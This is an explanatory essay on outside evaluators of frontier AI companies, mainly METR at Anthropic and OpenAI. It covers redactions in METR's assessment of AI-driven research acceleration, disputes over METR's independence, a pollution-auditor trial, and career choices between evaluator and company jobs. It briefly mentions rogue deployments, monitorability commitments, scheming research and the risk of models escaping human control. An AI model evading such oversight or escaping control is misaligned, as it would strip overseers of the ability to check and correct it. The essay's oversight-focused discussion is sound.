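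Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR's first assessment under the November agreements covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), although METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

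### What METR could say about Anthropic's research

METR's research assessment, published on November 5, shows how a company's power to redact can affect a report. It is only a partial guide to employee-like access, because METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced that arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's free model usage was mostly for data analysis.

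Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Their main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

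METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment faster may still have to wait for a model to train.

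Inside access revealed details of Anthropic's August risk report that outsiders could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

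In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly explains the increase.

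Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

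In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. He suggests that Congress obtain the full report. By contrast, METR said in its earlier report on rogue deployments at four companies that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no other redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Redaction may therefore be heaviest where the evidence would help competitors most, such as evidence about how to speed up AI research.

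The published evidence was still enough for people outside the assessment to draw their own conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compares the public findings with Anthropic's policy and concludes that the company has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anyone who disagrees can examine the same figures. If METR had published only a verdict, readers could have done little but decide whether to trust METR.

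### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has close ties to Anthropic, too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These objections concern different kinds of dependence, and some have stronger evidence than others.

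Gyges values the free model usage that METR accepts from AI companies at millions of dollars. METR uses it for evaluations, research and engineering, so losing it would hurt the organization even though it is not income. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's dependence on free usage seems hard to reconcile with operational independence.

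**Equity.** Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges describes a less direct link between Anthropic and METR through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR also recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. A ban on evaluators holding shares would not stop their donors from holding them.

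METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR have an accounting firm review its conflicts publicly. Disclosing a conflict does not remove it, but in a field this small, a ban on social ties would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

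Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can decline to work with them again. METR is also far smaller than Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. Several evaluators at the same company could compare their findings, but this would not make them independent if the company chose all of them.

METR's record of publishing criticism is better than Gyges's argument would suggest. In May 2026, METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year, and METR's November review again disagreed with the company. These reviews don't prove that METR has never softened a finding, but they are evidence that it can criticize Anthropic in public.

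Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. METR can criticize a risk report but cannot make Anthropic delay a model or open its records. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, but it would no longer have the access to see what happened next. Bank supervisors have access that is protected by law.

### Lessons from pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, that Raji and colleagues cited. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing system.

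Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when about 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The study also found that the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

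METR avoids part of the problem in Gujarat because it takes no fee from the companies it evaluates. But it depends on them for access, and the trial did not examine that kind of dependence. There are also few frontier AI companies and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would leave few possible pairings and might send evaluators to companies whose systems they know poorly. A pollution regulator backed the Gujarat trial, whereas embedded evaluation in the United States is voluntary.

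Repeat measurements are harder to adopt in AI evaluation, because nobody can measure the true probability that a model will escape human control the way an engineer can take a second reading from a chimney. A second evaluator could still repeat parts of METR's work, such as calculating the 1.9 figure or reading a random sample of transcripts. To check the redacted evidence, that evaluator would also need access to Anthropic's records.

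## Working for an outside evaluator compared with working inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies employ their own evaluators and safety researchers, and they often recruit from the same pool of people as METR and Apollo Research. A company job usually offers valuable shares, closer access to the models and a chance to change them. A job at an outside evaluator makes it easier to criticize the companies in public. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about which job does more to prevent a catastrophe.

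### 80,000 Hours' advice on company jobs

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours says that a job at a frontier company is the best way for some of its readers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but that other jobs at the same companies could be extremely harmful.

Among jobs inside AI companies, 80,000 Hours favors technical safety research, some governance work, designing the company's safety policies, and information security, such as protecting models from theft. It advises people to avoid most other roles, including making models more powerful, sales, marketing, fundraising and most operations work, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed. An in-house evaluation job would normally be among the favored roles. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs,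 so applicants need to watch for changes in the role they are offered.

The review drew on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers experts. It does not report how many people answered or how their answers divided, so readers cannot tell how widely experts share its verdict. It quotes one anonymous adviser in favor of taking jobs that advance AI. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds very little to progress but may learn a lot that is useful for safety. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

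80,000 Hours first published the review in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. In a forum post about the revision, 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version had made them more concerned about these jobs. The review now describes the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and the resignations of several senior safety staff in 2024. It also includes advice to be ready to quit, and to keep friends and savings that don't depend on the company.

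### What each worker can see and change

A company employee normally sees more than an outside evaluator. 80,000 Hours expects safety researchers inside a company to have stronger models, more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators. The embedded teams have narrowed this gap, but they are so small that a new recruit to METR may not get a place on one. However, an evaluator can compare companies, as METR did in its report on rogue deployments, while an employee rarely sees a rival's internal models.

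Only people inside an AI company can directly fix a problem with its model. Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. An outside evaluator who found a fault in Claude's character would have to persuade someone at Anthropic to correct it.

Neither an outside evaluator nor a company employee can normally delay a release alone. An employee can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, but 80,000 Hours thinks that in many cases this probably makes no difference and could backfire. Working inside a company also does not guarantee resources. OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but the team reportedly never got it. After several senior members resigned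 in 2024, citing a lack of support, OpenAI dissolved the team. An outside evaluator has less influence over daily decisions but, if the contract allows it, can publish a finding that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

### Speaking in public

Company researchers often need permission to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, said one reason he left Google DeepMind in 2025 was that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He moved to Anthropic, another AI company, where he evidently expected more freedom.

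Restrictions can continue after a person leaves an AI company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry.

Confidentiality agreements and redactions restrict what outside evaluators can publish too, but publishing criticism is part of their job. When METR disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports, it published the disagreement under its own name, and no METR employee had to act as a whistleblower.

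### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in a dispute over confidential information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both researchers, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was METR's technical contact during that investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

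OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. It also said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

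The three published a four-page letter on October 8, and each also described the dismissal on social media. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

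The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI has not said publicly who received what information, and the reasons Korbak and Wang describe come only from them, so the public evidence can't settle who is right. Only Korbak's account connects a dismissal to METR. If it is accurate, an employee can lose their job over conversations the company assigned them to have. Anyone in a similar role would be wise to get written rules for sharing information.

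The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work. OpenAI did not end the work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also warned in the letter that current employees had become afraid to speak. This matters to evaluators too, because frightened employees would probably tell them less.

Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on its safety research, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the safety team, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. It was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked.

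### Pay, shares and pressure on judgment

METR is a charity, so it has no shares to offer on top of salaries. In June, The Next Web (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as close to going public, which gave new recruits a chance to own shares before the public offering. In late 2025, a participant in an online discussion of Carlsmith's move informally estimated that Anthropic's total offers to mid-level engineers and researchers were about $550,000 a year, though the value of shares can change quickly.

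Employees receive their shares only if they stay until the shares vest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He could then say he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Others stay longer than they think they should, which is why 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs."

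Carlsmith planned to accept his shares, at least at first, although he recognized the conflict of interest. If employees persuaded Anthropic to leave the AI race, for example, they could lose a lot of money. He weighed this against the money he could donate, his own financial security, and his future freedom to choose work. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought shares affected his own judgment far less than his social circle and his wish to keep a stable, high-status job did. If he is right, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the pressure.

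Evaluators feel some of the same pressure, through their social ties to the companies and their need for access. Those who hope to work at Anthropic one day also have a personal reason not to offend it, but evaluators' pay does not rise with Anthropic's share price.

**Job security.** Evaluators depend on donors, investors and continued access, while company employees depend on their managers' trust. Company researchers can often find work at a rival. According to Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The article also reported that some of Anthropic's competitors used strict noncompete agreements to keep their best researchers. Someone who hopes to move later may want to check whether such an agreement would also cover a job at an evaluator.

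80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital in AI safety, because employees learn how the leading models work and meet many of the people who build them. It warns that colleagues can also change a person's views for bad reasons, and that evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company. Someone who plans to move from a company to an evaluator may therefore have to sell or give up their shares.

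### Whether the work speeds up AI

The main objection to company jobs in 80,000 Hours' review is that they may bring dangerous AI systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Even safety research can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, made models easier to control and more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree about which research does.

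Some people reply that their choice does not matter because the company would hire someone else. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate. Doing it better would make harmful work more harmful and good safety work more valuable.

A better reply is that slowing down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous. If computing power kept growing in the meantime, developers could suddenly use much more of it when they sped up again. A responsible company might also use a lead to set better standards. 80,000 Hours takes both possibilities seriously, but still thinks it is often reasonable to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress.

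Outside evaluators can speed up AI development too. A test that shows where a model fails shows its developer what to improve, and a method for drawing out hidden abilities could make a commercial product better. Even if evaluators keep their test questions private, the company learns from the score. Evaluators can concentrate on dangerous tendencies instead of useful skills, as Apollo Research does in its work on scheming.

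The size of this effect is uncertain, but it is probably smaller than the effect of working directly on larger models or better algorithms, which 80,000 Hours considers major sources of progress. An in-house evaluator probably has less protection against the effect, because the colleagues who train the next model can see the tests as well as the scores.

### Two people who chose differently

Carlsmith's case for working inside an AI company is strong because he is so worried about what the companies are doing. He thinks that their technology has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He supports international limits on AI development. He still concluded, with some uncertainty, that helping to shape Claude might be the most useful thing he could do. Anthropic was going to train Claude whether or not he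 joined, and the people who decide what character to aim for can affect every later conversation with the model. He came from a funder of AI safety work, so he was not comparing the job with one at an evaluator.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

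Benton would like AI progress to go no faster than it does today, and thinks people can build the technical means to enforce this. The obstacles he sees are a lack of political will and the risk that companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. He doubts that political will can develop while a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR, he wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have a stronger incentive to address the risks. This is also a reply to the objection that evaluations speed up AI, since governments can hardly limit abilities that nobody outside the companies has measured.

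He wrote this before starting at METR, so it describes his hopes for the job rather than his experience of it. His former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, also puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Benton and Carlsmith also both want limits on AI development. They disagree mainly about where one more person can help most. Carlsmith's choice makes sense if a careful employee can change how an important model behaves, while Benton's makes sense if competition will lead companies to overrule such employees until outsiders can see what the companies are doing.

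### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are a third kind of employer. Both have research and governance roles, and 80,000 Hours lists them among the top alternatives to company jobs. Their staff can develop many of the same skills as company employees without working for an AI company or depending on its donors. But neither can match the companies' pay, so recruiting is hard.

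### An engineer with two offers

Suppose an experienced machine-learning engineer has offers from METR and from Anthropic, where she would test models for dangerous abilities. METR's offer falls within the $285,548–$428,581 range it advertised for a cloud engineer in March 2026. Anthropic offers her $550,000, in line with the informal estimate, so it would pay about $120,000 to $265,000 more a year.

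She could lose much of that difference by leaving early. If $200,000 of Anthropic's offer were shares, her cash pay would be $350,000, well within METR's range. If she then resigned before any shares vested, as Coxon did, she might earn no more than at METR. She should therefore ask both employers about more than pay.

| What she should find out | A reason to choose Anthropic | A reason to choose METR |
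|---|---|---|
| What she would work on | She would also build fixes for the problems she finds | She would check safety claims at several companies |
| What she could see | METR would assign her only to tests of finished models | METR would place her on an embedded team |
| Whether the role could change | Her manager commits to keeping her on safety work | Anthropic could move her to making models more capable |
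| What she could publish | Her prospective team has published unwelcome findings | METR's agreements let it publish its conclusions |
| What happens if she leaves | She could speak freely and work anywhere | Her contract would restrict criticism or her next job |
| Her own circumstances | She has savings and readily disagrees with colleagues | She would find it hard to give up unvested shares |

The work itself should matter most. If she is good at building safeguards and Anthropic would let her build them, she could probably achieve more there, provided she is prepared to quit. If Anthropic can't tell her what she would be doing in a year, or she mainly wants to inform the public, METR is the better choice.
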